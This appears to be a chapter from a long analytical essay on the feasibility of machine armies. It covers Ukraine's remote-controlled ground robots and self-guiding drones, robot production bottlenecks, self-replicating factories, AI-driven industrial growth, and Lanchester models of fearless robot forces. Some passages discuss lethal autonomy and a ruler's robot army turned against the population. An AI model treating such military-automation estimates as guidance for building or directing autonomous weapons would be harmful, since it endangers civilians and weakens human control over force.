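In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had taken an enemy position using only ground robots and drones, for the first time in the war. Janes noted that he did not give the date, the unit or the machines. According to Deccan Herald, the attack took place in the Kharkiv region in the summer of 2025, against a trench where Ukraine had already lost soldiers. Operators drove several small wagons across a valley, each carrying 30 kilograms of explosives. An aerial drone dropped a bomb to clear the way, then one wagon drove in and blew up while the others waited and watched.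 A cardboard sign with a message of surrender then appeared above the trench, and two Russian soldiers walked over to the Ukrainian lines.

People planned this attack and steered the wagons remotely, which put machines in danger instead of soldiers. An earlier attack without infantry, near Lyptsi in December 2024, also relied on manual remote control, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026), which summarises a CSIS report.

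In January 2026 three more Russian soldiers surrendered to a ground robot near Lyman. The Lowy Institute calls this probably the first recorded surrender to a remotely piloted ground vehicle, although the two men in the Kharkiv region had surrendered during a robot attack months earlier. Fedorov, the defence minister at the time, said that Ukraine's unmanned systems had led more than 100 Russians to lay down their arms that winter. Such surrenders depend on someone recognising them. A remote operator can read a cardboard sign and hold back the next robot, but a machine that attacked on its own would have to understand the sign without human help.

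Later attacks were more elaborate, but people still controlled them from a distance. In February 2026, Ukrainian robots attacked a school in Kupiansk at night in a snowstorm. Russian soldiers inside had put nets over the windows to keep drones out. One robot fired rockets at the building to drive the soldiers from the windows, and two others drove up to it or inside and exploded, killing at least nine soldiers, Deccan Herald reports. The drivers and pilots sat in a city far from the front. *Ukraine Clears Russian Position Near Kupiansk Using Only Robots, Video* (Khomenko, 2026) quotes the same corps as saying that a robot-only attack in the area involved "dozens" of planners, scouts, operators, engineers, mechanics and communications specialists.

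The ground robot that held a position for over a month also had human help. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) explains that drones watched the intersection for 45 days and passed targets to a remote operator. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat put an armed robot ashore on the Kinburn Spit, a strip of Russian-held land on the Black Sea. Bidochko describes the robot's machine gun as remotely operated, with AI-assisted targeting.

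Sending more robots has not yet solved the problem. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reports that Russian drones defeated the attack, though he thinks the next 28 might get through. One Ukrainian officer told the Lowy Institute that in some conditions drones and rough terrain keep ground robots from reaching their destination four times out of five.

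### Drones that finish an attack alone

Some small attack drones can complete an attack without their pilot, and in this respect they are ahead of ground robots. The pilot flies towards the target by video and marks it on the screen. Software on the drone then compares each new video frame with the marked image, finds the best match and steers towards it until impact. The pilot is least able to help in the last few hundred metres, where the drone often loses its signal as it drops behind trees or comes close to a jammer.

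CSIS found from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers that self-guidance raised hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%. At 15% per drone, eight hand-flown drones have about a 73% chance of hitting the target at least once, while two self-guiding drones at 75% have a 94% chance. The Decoder reports that one company's guidance module costs $50 to $100, and that the most widely used system can follow a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres per hour. Soldiers learn to use such systems in half an hour to a day.

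The drone here has a great deal of autonomy in how it moves but almost none in choosing its target. CSIS says that operators can override the automatic functions at any time, but they can't override a drone that has lost its radio link, because the override would have to travel over that link. The operator of such a drone can't call off the attack in the last few seconds, even if a child has run into the road.

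CSIS also found no system on the Ukrainian battlefield that finds, selects and attacks targets by itself. There may be at least one exception, the Russian V2U drone, which according to Ukrainian intelligence hunts for its own targets under jamming. The gap between weapons that follow a target marked by a person and weapons that choose their own is shrinking. Recognition software in combat can now pick out tanks, vehicles and infantry at an average of one kilometre, up from 300 metres, so a manufacturer could in principle let the software mark the target as well as follow it. The software would make fewer mistakes with tanks than with people on foot, who are more likely to be civilians.

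### How long support roles will dominate

RAND argued in April 2026 that for the foreseeable future ground robots would be most useful in supporting roles and would not directly replace infantry. Human infantry can climb, jump and wade across ground that stops wheels and tracks. Most robots depend on a vulnerable link to an operator, and driving without one is extremely hard. RAND contrasted this with Waymo's driverless taxis, which have road markings and traffic laws to guide them. It said autonomy on ground robots was then mostly used for jobs such as highlighting enemy positions for the operator.

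Robots have since begun to drive themselves at the front. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that a ground robot covered almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering, so its crew could watch for mines and Russian drones. *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) describes a mission that used Tencore's driving software and that the company calls a world first.

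RAND's description of the technology is therefore already out of date, but its forecast has held up. Software that follows a pre-scanned route suits a supply run repeated every night, but an assault crosses ground that the attackers haven't been able to scan and that shellfire keeps changing. Better self-driving might even raise the share of support missions for a while. Bidochko finds that most systems described as autonomous still follow set paths or avoid simple obstacles while operators make the important decisions. Bidochko also cites an estimate by the head of Ark Robotics, a drone company, that at most 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous.

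Tests outside Ukraine are moving towards combat. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested four ground vehicles that detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats. Simulated threats don't surrender or turn out to be civilians, so the test is better evidence of coordination than of judgement.

The most general reason to expect faster change is Binder's claim that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. This is almost true by definition for Ukraine's ground robots, because driving one is already a remote job. The people who attacked the school in Kupiansk used screens and controls in a distant city. Binder adds that operators have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, which shows that machines can do skilled physical work when competently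 controlled. Language models already run robot arms and fly drones, but in August 2026 Binder judged that existing AI was not close to doing every job a person can do.

Even if such an AI arrived soon, it would not be enough to give an army robot infantry. It would have to run on the robot itself, because jamming would cut off a remote AI just as it cuts off a remote human driver. It would also have to drive better than skilled people, who often fail. Bidochko describes a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The Russians destroyed six ground robots on their way to him before a seventh brought him home. An AI with a human driver's skill would probably have lost most of them too.

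For now, the second premise is close to true for driving along a known route and for the last seconds of a drone's flight. It is mostly false for fighting, where people still choose nearly all the targets. An AI only as good as today's operators would still let an army use more robots than it has people to operate. A commander who lost 28 robots in one attack could send 280 in the next without finding 280 drivers, if a factory could supply the robots.

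## Mass production and machines that build machines

Whether a factory could supply those 280 robots depends on what kind they are. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimated how many robots of each kind the world made in 2025 and how quickly output had been doubling since 2022.

| Robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
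|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | about 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. The first premise's claim about large numbers is already true for drones but far from true for humanoids. The makers of small attack drones started in craft workshops during the war in Ukraine and grew to produce more than two million a year.

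### Why the humanoid boom is a poor guide

If the number of humanoids keeps doubling every six months, the 16,000 of 2025 will become 64,000 in 2026 and more than 65 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière made a similar calculation, got about 75 million and called the result much more speculative than their other projections. It is easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers also want today's humanoids for research or publicity, because the robots can't yet do much useful work. That demand will probably run out well before it reaches millions. Four-legged robots are a better guide to future growth, since their buyers use them for inspection and security.

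The boom has continued so far. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). If fourth-quarter shipments only match the third quarter's, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, somewhat below the trend. Monthly shipments rose from about 3,700 in the first half of the year to about 5,300 in the third quarter, which implies a doubling time of roughly eight months.

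These counts are unreliable. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three for the first half of the year: 19,100 worldwide, more than 22,000 worldwide, and more than 30,000 from Chinese firms alone. The Chinese maker UBTECH sold 16,123 humanoids in those six months, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). Its competitor AgiBot shipped 9,700, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Their combined total of nearly 26,000 exceeds Counterpoint's worldwide figure, so the organizations counting humanoids evidently define the term differently.

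Size probably explains much of the disagreement. Only 921 of UBTECH's robots were full-size, and these brought in about 640,000 yuan (roughly $96,000) each. Many of the others may be too small to carry a soldier's load. A general who reads that the world made 50,000 humanoids this year would still need to know how many of them could lift a box of ammunition.

### What a wartime rush could add

To estimate how a sudden need for robots might change these trends, Denain and Rivière looked at past rushes to produce complex goods. US fighter production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the demand shock of the Second World War and 2.8 a year after it, so the annual growth factor became about 2.2 times as large. For Soviet tanks, the factor became about 1.4 times as large, rising from 1.32 to 1.91. They used these two ratios as the range for robots.

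Output of four-legged robots now grows about 2.3-fold a year. If a rush to build them made that multiplier 1.4 to 2.2 times as large, output would grow 3.2-fold to 5.1-fold a year and double every five to seven months. Denain and Rivière give doubling times of five to eight months for these robots, and 10 to 16 months for mature products such as drones and robotic arms. The American synthetic rubber industry is a reason not to expect faster growth, since it took four years to build from almost nothing, even in wartime and with huge government funding.

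Building factories is one cause of delay. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for a robot factory in China if funding is unlimited. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, though a company can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months.

They also used the plans of Agility, an American manufacturer, to estimate how much factory space robots need. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take around 10 square kilometres, equal to about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. UBTECH's new factory in Liuzhou, in southern China, covers 14,000 square metres and can make 10,000 robots a year, so making 10 million would take a thousand such factories, covering 14 square kilometres. This rough figure agrees fairly well with the first estimate, though both depend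 on what the makers say they will achieve.

Once a production line exists, its output can rise quickly. Xinhua's *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026) reports that the Chinese company PrimeBOT went from 10 robots a day to 240 in 37 days. Xinhua also says that PrimeBOT made its second 5,000 robots in two weeks. That would take about 360 a day, so the company must have other lines or count loosely. In Liuzhou a robot comes off the line every 10 minutes. At that pace the plant reaches its 10,000 a year in about 208 eight-hour days. Running day and night, it could in theory make more than 50,000 a year if suppliers delivered five times as many parts.

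### The reducer limit

Denain and Rivière listed the parts of a fairly simple humanoid and divided the world's yearly output of each part by the number that one robot needs. Most parts are plentiful. The world makes seven billion cameras a year, for example. The scarcest are the precision reducers in the joints:

- 3 million planetary reducers / 6 per robot = 500,000 robots a year
- 2 million cycloidal reducers / 4 per robot = 500,000 robots a year
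- 12 million strain wave reducers / 12 per robot = 1 million robots a year

The limit of 500,000 is about 30 times the output of 2025. Reaching it would require humanoid makers to get every reducer in the world, leaving none for factory robots, so the practical limit is lower. If reducers became plentiful, torque sensors and precise joint encoders would limit output to about 1.25 million robots a year.

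The limit also depends on the robots' design. Tesla's Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers copied this design, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers. An army could avoid this by giving most of its robots simple grippers. Robots with very little gearing, such as Alex, should also reduce demand for precision reducers.

Reducer makers can expand. They must work to tolerances of micrometres, but they don't need the clean rooms of a chip factory. Liao (2026), in *Humanoid robot demand boosts planetary gear reducers*, reports that these gears have become a key source of growth for the manufacturer Apex Dynamics. China's market for strain wave (harmonic) reducers should grow from 3.8 billion yuan in 2025 to 4.8 billion in 2026, according to Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026). At that rate,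 26% a year, the market would double in three years. That fits Denain and Rivière's minimum forecast that output will double by 2028, but it falls short of the quadrupling they forecast by 2030, unless prices are dropping and the number of reducers is rising faster than sales revenue.

Suppliers are still learning to make robot parts in bulk. At a robotics conference in August 2026, the head of the Chinese business of Schaeffler, a German parts maker, described stamping a type of reducer that competitors machine slowly from metal. He also said a single robot joint still takes dozens of bolts, according to Science and Technology Daily's *人形机器人瞄准百万台产量* (2026). A robot with 29 joints, like Alex, would need several hundred bolts for its joints alone.

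Denain and Rivière combine all this in a scenario in which robots suddenly become useful for most manual work at the end of 2027. The table gives the yearly production rates they think the world could reach by the end of 2030.

| Robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | more than 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | about 20 million |
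| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Wartime growth rates alone would give 10 to 30 million humanoids a year. The ranges in the table are lower because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, and because reducer output would have to grow about tenfold to support even five million. These estimates are very uncertain and assume that robots become that useful. But even the low end of the range for humanoids, 1.5 million a year, is close to the number of people in the largest armed forces. The robots' limited abilities are therefore more likely than production capacity to prevent a humanoid army in 2030.

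### What it takes for machines to copy themselves

In all of these estimates, people run the factories. The third premise is that machines could replace the army's losses without people. This requires self-replication, in which a machine or group of machines builds working copies of itself.

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to seriously study machines that copy themselves. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, describes his thought experiment (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982). A machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts and carries a tape of instructions. It picks up a part, checks whether it is the one the tape calls for, and throws it back if not. Once it has the right part, it finds the next one and joins the two. When the new body is complete, the machine copies its tape into it and switches it on.

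Von Neumann's machine uses its tape in two ways. It follows the instructions on the tape to build the body, then copies the tape without interpreting it. The tape therefore never has to describe itself, which answers an old objection that a machine that builds itself would need a plan of itself, including a plan of the plan, and so on forever. Von Neumann later proved that self-reproduction is possible in a mathematical model, a grid of simple cells that can each be in 29 states.

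Most of the practical difficulty lies in supplying the parts. The NASA team gave the example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into an otherwise finished twin. It could reproduce very easily, but only because someone else had made the twin. To rule out such cases, the team required closure in matter, energy and information, which means the system must be able to make all its parts, power all its processes and control them. It must also make enough of each part, fast enough.

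Closing the gaps is a long job, because each machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own. Suppose a factory contains 1,000 kinds of parts, and making each kind requires on average r new kinds that the factory does not yet make. The new kinds require further kinds in turn, so

total kinds of parts = 1,000 / (1 − r), if r is less than 1

The list ends at 10,000 kinds if r is 0.9, but never ends if r is 1 or more. Human industry as a whole makes all its own machines, so the list does end somewhere, but Freitas and Gilbreath wrote that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

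Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that 90 to 96% closure was attainable for some products. Engineers called the rest, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, "vitamin parts", because a system needs little of them but can't work without them. At 96% closure, an 80-kilogram robot would need only about three kilograms of these parts.

The NASA team sketched a 100-ton "seed" factory for the Moon that would make 100 tons of its own materials each year. If each factory built its own copy, there would be 512 after ten working years. If the factories all worked together on each new copy, there would be about 12,000 in the same time, because a thousand factories could finish the next one in a thousandth of a year and it would start work at once. Nobody has built such a factory on the Moon or on Earth.

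### Robots in robot factories today

When a company says that robots build its robots, it may mean that robots do some of the jobs on an assembly line or that they run the whole factory. An army that needs no people at all would require more than either, because its whole supply chain, from the mine to the finished robot, would have to run without workers.

The Liuzhou factory, which started production on 12 September 2026, counts as an assembly line. Gasgoo reports that UBTECH's humanoids work alongside human staff, where they stack, unstack and load goods and carry them around the plant. Robotic arms and automatic carts do other work, and a software system schedules production and deliveries. UBTECH announced that robots "assist" with manufacturing, testing and storage in the current phase, Kanchwala reports in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*.

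This is useful work, but it is closer to the robot with the fuse than to von Neumann's machine, because the robots handle parts that arrive from elsewhere. It also isn't entirely new, since robotic arms have helped make other robots for years. Some workshops run machine tools overnight with nobody there, but that is a long way from a factory that can maintain itself and deal with its own breakdowns. As of 2026, no supply chain runs without people.

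### How fast an automated industry could grow

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) gives an early estimate of how fast robots could multiply if they could do all the work. Davidson and Hadshar call the paper a rough research note. They divide the process into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, perhaps by watching through cameras and giving advice in real time. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would make workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that twice as many people would do manual work once AI had taken over the office jobs. Together, these gains would multiply today's output by roughly ten. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. In the third, tiny machines build things on a very small scale, and the number of machines might double in days or weeks. This doubling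 time is based on an analogy with animals, such as rats, which can double their numbers in about six weeks, so it is weak evidence about factories.

The second stage matters most for a machine army, and Forethought estimates its speed in two ways. The first uses American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (printed as billions in the note, evidently by mistake). At that rate, factories would take about two years to produce new equipment equal to their own value. Davidson and Hadshar think very capable AI managers could make this two to four times faster, so they estimate a year or less.

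The other estimate starts from a single robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night does three times as much, and Davidson and Hadshar double that because AI would direct the robot as well as the best workers. Its work is then worth $240,000 a year, so a robot that costs $100,000 to build pays for itself in five months. But a growing fleet also needs new factories, and building them quickly is expensive, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Free AI labour for design and management might halve that.

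Both methods give a doubling time of about a year, but other choices of factor could give very different results. Elsewhere in the note, Davidson and Hadshar put the first doublings at "a few years". The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

Binder replaces most of these guesses with data about real industries. The method again goes back to von Neumann, who asked how fast an economy can grow if it turns everything it makes into more capacity. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) explains that the good with the lowest ratio of output to input limits the growth of the whole economy. The economy grows fastest with the mix of activities that makes this lowest ratio as high as possible.

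Suppose a year's production uses 100 tonnes of steel and 10 machines, and yields 220 tonnes of steel and 18 machines. That is enough steel to expand production 2.2-fold the next year but only enough machines to expand it 1.8-fold, so the economy grows 1.8-fold and has steel left over. If some machines switch from making steel to making machines, both ratios might reach 2, and the economy would then double every year.

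*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the technical version of Binder's calculation, applies the same rule to the US government's industry tables:

1. Besides each industry's purchases, the calculation includes the buildings and equipment it owns for each dollar of output.
2. Robots and computers replace the workers. A $30,000 robot body does the work of about four full-time employees because it hardly ever stops, and $425,000 of data-centre equipment does the thinking for about 130.
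3. A computer finds the mix of industries that can grow fastest together. It contains much more machinery and metal production than today's economy, and fewer shops and services.
4. Poorer ores, a costlier power grid and the time it takes to build things all reduce the growth rate.

Output would double in 1.2 years if factories worked at the rate they could reach in an emergency, and in nine months if they ran every hour of the week. Robots are a small part of the total cost. Before the adjustments in the last step, output would double in just over two years even if robots and computing cost ten times as much and factories kept today's hours.

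All of this assumes that people consume none of the extra output. Growth is roughly proportional to the share reinvested, so an economy that doubles in ten months when it reinvests everything doubles in 20 months when it reinvests half and spends the other half on people, which is the figure Binder gives. A government that wanted an army quickly could presumably reinvest more.

Growth would start slowly because today's economy has the wrong mix of industries. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* projects that machinery and metal production would double within months, while electricity production would take years. If factories run at emergency rates, the number of robots would pass 20 million around the fourth year and reach the hundreds of millions by the eighth. This is broadly consistent with the more optimistic of Denain and Rivière's figures, which they reached by a different method,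 counting parts and factories.

The estimate could also be too low. American factories use expensive machinery to save on wages, which would make little sense if robot labour were almost free. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* drops the offices and personnel departments, and allows cheaper equipment that wears out sooner and some production methods from as far back as 1947. The doubling time falls to between four and eight months. At such speeds construction delays become much more important. If new equipment takes a time L to start working, then

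growth rate = a × e^(−growth rate × L)

where a is the growth rate without any delay. With a six-month delay, a doubling time of 12 months becomes nearly 16, and a doubling time of six months becomes more than nine. Making the factories more productive then helps less and less, because the economy is mostly waiting for new ones to open.

Both estimates come to about a year, but they are not independent. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the method based on factory equipment, and both estimates assume AI that can do all the work. They are good evidence that physics and the cost of machinery would allow very fast growth, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone will build an industry that needs no people.

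### One missing part

Suppose a fleet of 100,000 robots doubles every year. After ten years it contains 102 million robots. Now suppose the robots can make everything except their reducers, which they have to buy from outside suppliers who make enough for 500,000 robots a year and never expand. The figures below are in millions and ignore wear and losses.

| Year | Makes all its own parts | Buys its reducers |
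|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 102.4 | 4.3 |

For the first three years, both fleets double every year and stay the same size. In the fourth year, the fleet that buys its reducers needs 800,000 new sets to double again but can get only 500,000. It then grows by 500,000 robots a year, and by year ten the other fleet is about 24 times as large. The smaller fleet may still make well over 95% of its own parts by weight.

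Losses make the shortage worse. A fleet with a fixed supply eventually levels off at

fleet size = yearly supply × average life of a robot

The fleet levels off at 2.5 million robots if they last five years, but at 125,000 if they survive only three months at the front, even if the factories could build more bodies.

The fleet's owner could overcome a shortage of precision reducers if suppliers expand, designers find a joint that doesn't need them, or the robots learn to run the machine tools that make them. A rival might try to block all three, since the shortage would help restrain the force. Reducers are probably among the easier parts to start producing, because a good machine shop can learn to make them, while advanced chips look much harder.

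### Objections to explosive growth

Some jobs may resist automation. If people still had to do one task in twenty, Binder's limit on economic growth would be twentyfold, which an economy doubling every year would reach in a little over four years. Binder thinks AI will probably have learned the remaining tasks by then. This argument is convincing for a peaceful country that can retrain its workers. It is less convincing for a ruler whose machine army is fighting the population, because the people who do the last twentieth of the work could refuse. Workers retrained from unrelated jobs, such as accounting, would also be slow at making tools.

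Companies may also take years to adopt the new machines. Binder replies that this would delay the explosion without stopping it, and that a few years are a "rounding error" when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That may be a fair answer to an economist, but a few years matter a great deal in an arms race. A two-year delay in the leading country could erase the fourfold advantage that Binder expects from a two-year lead, and it would give other countries time to notice what was happening.

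Governments could forbid it. Binder thinks a ban would be very hard to maintain because the profits would be enormous and an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, so some country would eventually allow it. This is plausible over decades, but the industry is currently highly concentrated. Chinese manufacturers made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). A country starting from nothing would first have to build up suppliers of gears, motors and chips, so the decisions of a few governments could make a large difference for some years.

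Raw materials are the weakest objection. Mining is only about 1% of output in Binder's economy, so even large increases in its cost would hardly slow growth. A hundred million robots of 80 kilograms each would weigh eight million tonnes, while the world mines about 2.5 billion tonnes of iron ore a year. Copper is scarcer. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that the copper content of the poorest ore in use would fall from about 0.5% today to 0.15% in an economy ten times as large, close to the point where extraction may become vastly more expensive. Aluminium could replace most of the copper, but motors wound with it are about 1.3 times as heavy, which is a bigger drawback in a walking robot than in a factory. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown about fourfold. Switching to solar, batteries and nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years, still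 extremely fast.

Chips are a more serious worry, and readers of the technical version raised it. One argued that chip factories are so complex and slow to build that extra money might not speed them up enough. The reply was that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could build more chip factories early to make up for the delay, but that the tables might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. Tables that measure some 400 industries in dollars are good at showing whether an economy has enough steel or electricity, but they can miss a shortage of one special machine. The reducer example shows how much damage such a shortage can do.

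Limited consumer demand would hardly constrain the production of a robot army. When another reader asked who would buy all these goods, since people can only want so many cars, someone replied that there is no limit to how expensive an arms race can get. Two rival states could keep ordering robots long after every household had enough.

An owner may not need to fully automate robot production. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 to 120,000 workers could run factories that make 10 million humanoids a year, not counting the workers who make the parts. A government could recruit that many people from one medium-sized city and pay them well. Automating their jobs would increase robot output only slightly, but it would remove the last people on the assembly lines who could strike.

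## No fear of loss: what changes when an army cannot be frightened

A machine army supplied by automated factories would have no workers who might strike and, according to the fourth premise, no soldiers who might run away.

"Fear" covers three things here. Soldiers dread death and injury. Units have a break point, at which they stop fighting. Governments are reluctant to take casualties, because dead soldiers can turn the public against a war. A machine army has no dread of death or injury, but it may still have a break point if its owner programs one. Robots remove only part of a government's reluctance to fight, because its leaders can still lose money, territory and their own lives.

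### What dread does to soldiers

Fear slows soldiers long before it makes them run. Wainstein (1986), in *The Relationship of Battle Damage to Unit Combat Performance*, quotes a sergeant who landed on Omaha Beach in 1944 and found that fear and fatigue had about the same effect on an advance. A few casualties from anti-personnel mines could make a whole attacking unit cautious. Soldiers under fire also misjudge the enemy. When American divisions attacked Germany's Siegfried Line in 1944, they reported "heavy" resistance in actions in which they suffered from 38 to 972 casualties.

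Robots could keep the same pace after the first mine exploded. Near misses can keep a human squad in its trench, but a gunner would have to hit robots to pin them down. Robots also don't need sleep, and a humanoid whose battery runs down needs only a fresh one. In a British Army exercise in 1976, soldiers who did not sleep at all became ineffective after three days, while those who slept three hours a night could keep going for nine days or more.

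Fear is also useful because it makes soldiers careful. A soldier who is afraid of a mined road looks for another route, but a robot will keep driving down it unless someone has written software that makes it equally careful.

### When units stop fighting

US Army manuals count an enemy unit as suppressed when it has lost 3% of its people or equipment, neutralised at 10% and destroyed at 30%. *Breakpoints in U.S. Army Doctrine* (Woodford, 2018) reports that nobody seems to know where these figures came from. Many computer models of combat use a similar rule and take a unit out of the fight at 30 or 40% casualties.

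Dorothy Kneeland Clark made the first proper study of the question in 1954, using the records of American infantry battalions in Europe in the Second World War. The Dupuy Institute's *What Is A Breakpoint?* (2018) reprints her definition: a unit reaches its break point when it can no longer carry out its mission. She identified that moment from what each battalion did rather than from its orders, because a commander might order a retreat hours after a battalion had collapsed, or pull out one that could have held much longer.

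Clark analysed 43 breaks. In nine, the enemy stopped an attacking battalion, which reorganised within a day and attacked again. In 21, the attackers had to switch to defence, and in 13, defenders withdrew under orders. She discarded five cases of outright collapse because four came from the same engagement. She had expected very heavy losses in these five, but most of the average losses were only slightly higher than those of attackers who had switched to defence.

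The losses varied widely. In 15 of the 43 cases the battalion had lost more than 40% of its strength before it broke, according to the Dupuy Institute's *C-WAM 4 (Breakpoints)* (2018). But in Clark's 30 broken attacks, listed in Helmbold's *Decision in Battle* (1971), the share of enlisted men lost on the day of the break and the two days before ranged from 3% to 33%, with a median of about 14%. Clark concluded that a fixed casualty percentage was "a gross oversimplification not supported by combat data." She thought failures of leadership, fire support, reinforcement and communications were the most frequent and powerful of the other influences.

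Helmbold, who worked at RAND, then tested a more flexible version of the rule, in which each side gives up when its losses reach its own break point, which varies by chance from battle to battle. He worked out what pattern of losses this would produce and found that it differed from historical battles in several essential respects. Of 346 loss figures in one of his tables, 89% were below 30%, and only five were 95% or higher. Forces rarely fight to annihilation unless they have no way to retreat.

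Robert McQuie, a US Army analyst, studied why forces gave up in 52 battles between 1941 and 1982. The Dupuy Institute's *Battle Outcomes* (2017) reproduces his results. The main reason was enemy manoeuvre, such as encirclement, a breakthrough or the retreat of a neighbouring unit, in 64% of cases. It was losses of people or equipment in 10%, and a lack of reserves in 12%. Most forces had lost less than a tenth of their people when they gave up.

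Some human units have also kept fighting through heavy losses. At Neuve Chapelle in March 1915, the Second Scottish Rifles lost 469 of 700 men in a day, and the next evening a second lieutenant lined up the survivors for another attack. Units fought on in 43 of the 54 actions Wainstein collected. He looked for heavily damaged units, so this isn't a typical rate, but it means heavy losses often fail to stop people.

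These findings make the fourth premise less important than it first appears. Encirclement would stop many robots too, because they would soon run out of charged batteries. A machine might fight until its power ran out when a human commander might surrender at once, but that could mean only a few more hours of fighting and further losses. An army without a break point can still lose. On Iwo Jima in 1945, most of the roughly 20,000 Japanese defenders died instead of surrendering, and the Americans took the island anyway.

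### What fearlessness is worth in a simple battle

Fearlessness should matter most in a battle of attrition, in which two forces shoot at each other until one has had enough. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester described such battles with two equations during the First World War. If both sides have equal weapons, then

human losses per hour = k × number of machines

machine losses per hour = k × number of humans

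where k is the number of enemies that each fighter knocks out per hour. Suppose 1,000 humans face 800 machines. At first, the machines lose ten for every eight humans they hit, and the gap widens as their numbers fall.

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, shows how to find the winner without following the battle hour by hour. In a short time, the square of the number of humans falls by about 2 × humans × k × machines. The square of the number of machines falls by the same amount, so the difference between the two squares never changes:

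humans² − machines² = 1,000² − 800² = 360,000

This is Lanchester's square law. It implies that a side's fighting strength is its effectiveness per unit times the square of its numbers.

If both sides break at 30% losses, the machines stop when 560 are left. At that point the number of humans is √(360,000 + 560²), or about 821. The humans have lost only 18%, so they win.

If the machines never break, the battle continues until the humans are down to 700. About 361 machines then remain (√(700² − 360,000)). The machines win, despite losing more than half their force.

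A fearless force would need at least 715 machines to beat the 1,000 humans, since √(1,000² − 700²) is about 714.1. Machines that broke at 30% losses would need to match the humans' numbers or have better weapons. Because strength depends on the square of numbers, 715 of them would need weapons (1,000 / 715)², or about 1.96, times as effective. Fearlessness is therefore worth about as much as doubling each machine's fighting effectiveness.

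This result depends heavily on the 30% figure, which is a convention with little evidence behind it. It also depends on aimed fire. If both sides fire blindly into areas of equal size, each shot is more likely to hit the larger force, and with equal weapons the two sides lose equal numbers. The table gives the number of fearless machines needed to beat 1,000 humans in each case.

| Humans break at | Aimed fire | Blind fire |
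|---|---|---|
| 10% losses | 436 | just over 100 |
| 30% losses | 715 | just over 300 |
| 50% losses | 867 | just over 500 |

Against humans who break easily, fearlessness would be worth a great deal, while against the Scottish Rifles it would be worth very little.

Tactics can also cancel out the advantage of fearlessness. Suppose the 800 fearless machines arrive in two groups of 400, and the humans can fight one group at a time. The humans have about 917 people left after destroying the first group and about 825 after destroying the second, so they never get near their break point. MacKay uses a similar example to explain why armies try not to divide their forces. Robots would face the same problem if jammed radios or blocked roads made them arrive in small groups.

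The equations fit real battles poorly. MacKay suspects this is because the model assumes constant slaughter without regard to tactics, while the battles with good records were mostly series of small engagements. Researchers have applied the model to Iwo Jima, Kursk, the Ardennes and Ukraine, with disappointing results that *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes to the randomness of combat. McQuie called the equations "a drastic misstatement of what drives the outcome of combat." If he is right that losses seldom decide battles, the doubling applies only to the minority of fights that losses do decide.

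### Robots that know when to leave

A force that never withdraws also risks losing every machine. Suppose its owner sends 700 robots instead of the 715 that would have won narrowly. By the formula for survivors in *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026), the humans destroy all 700 and have about 714 people left, just above their break point. If the robots had withdrawn at 30% losses, 490 would have survived.

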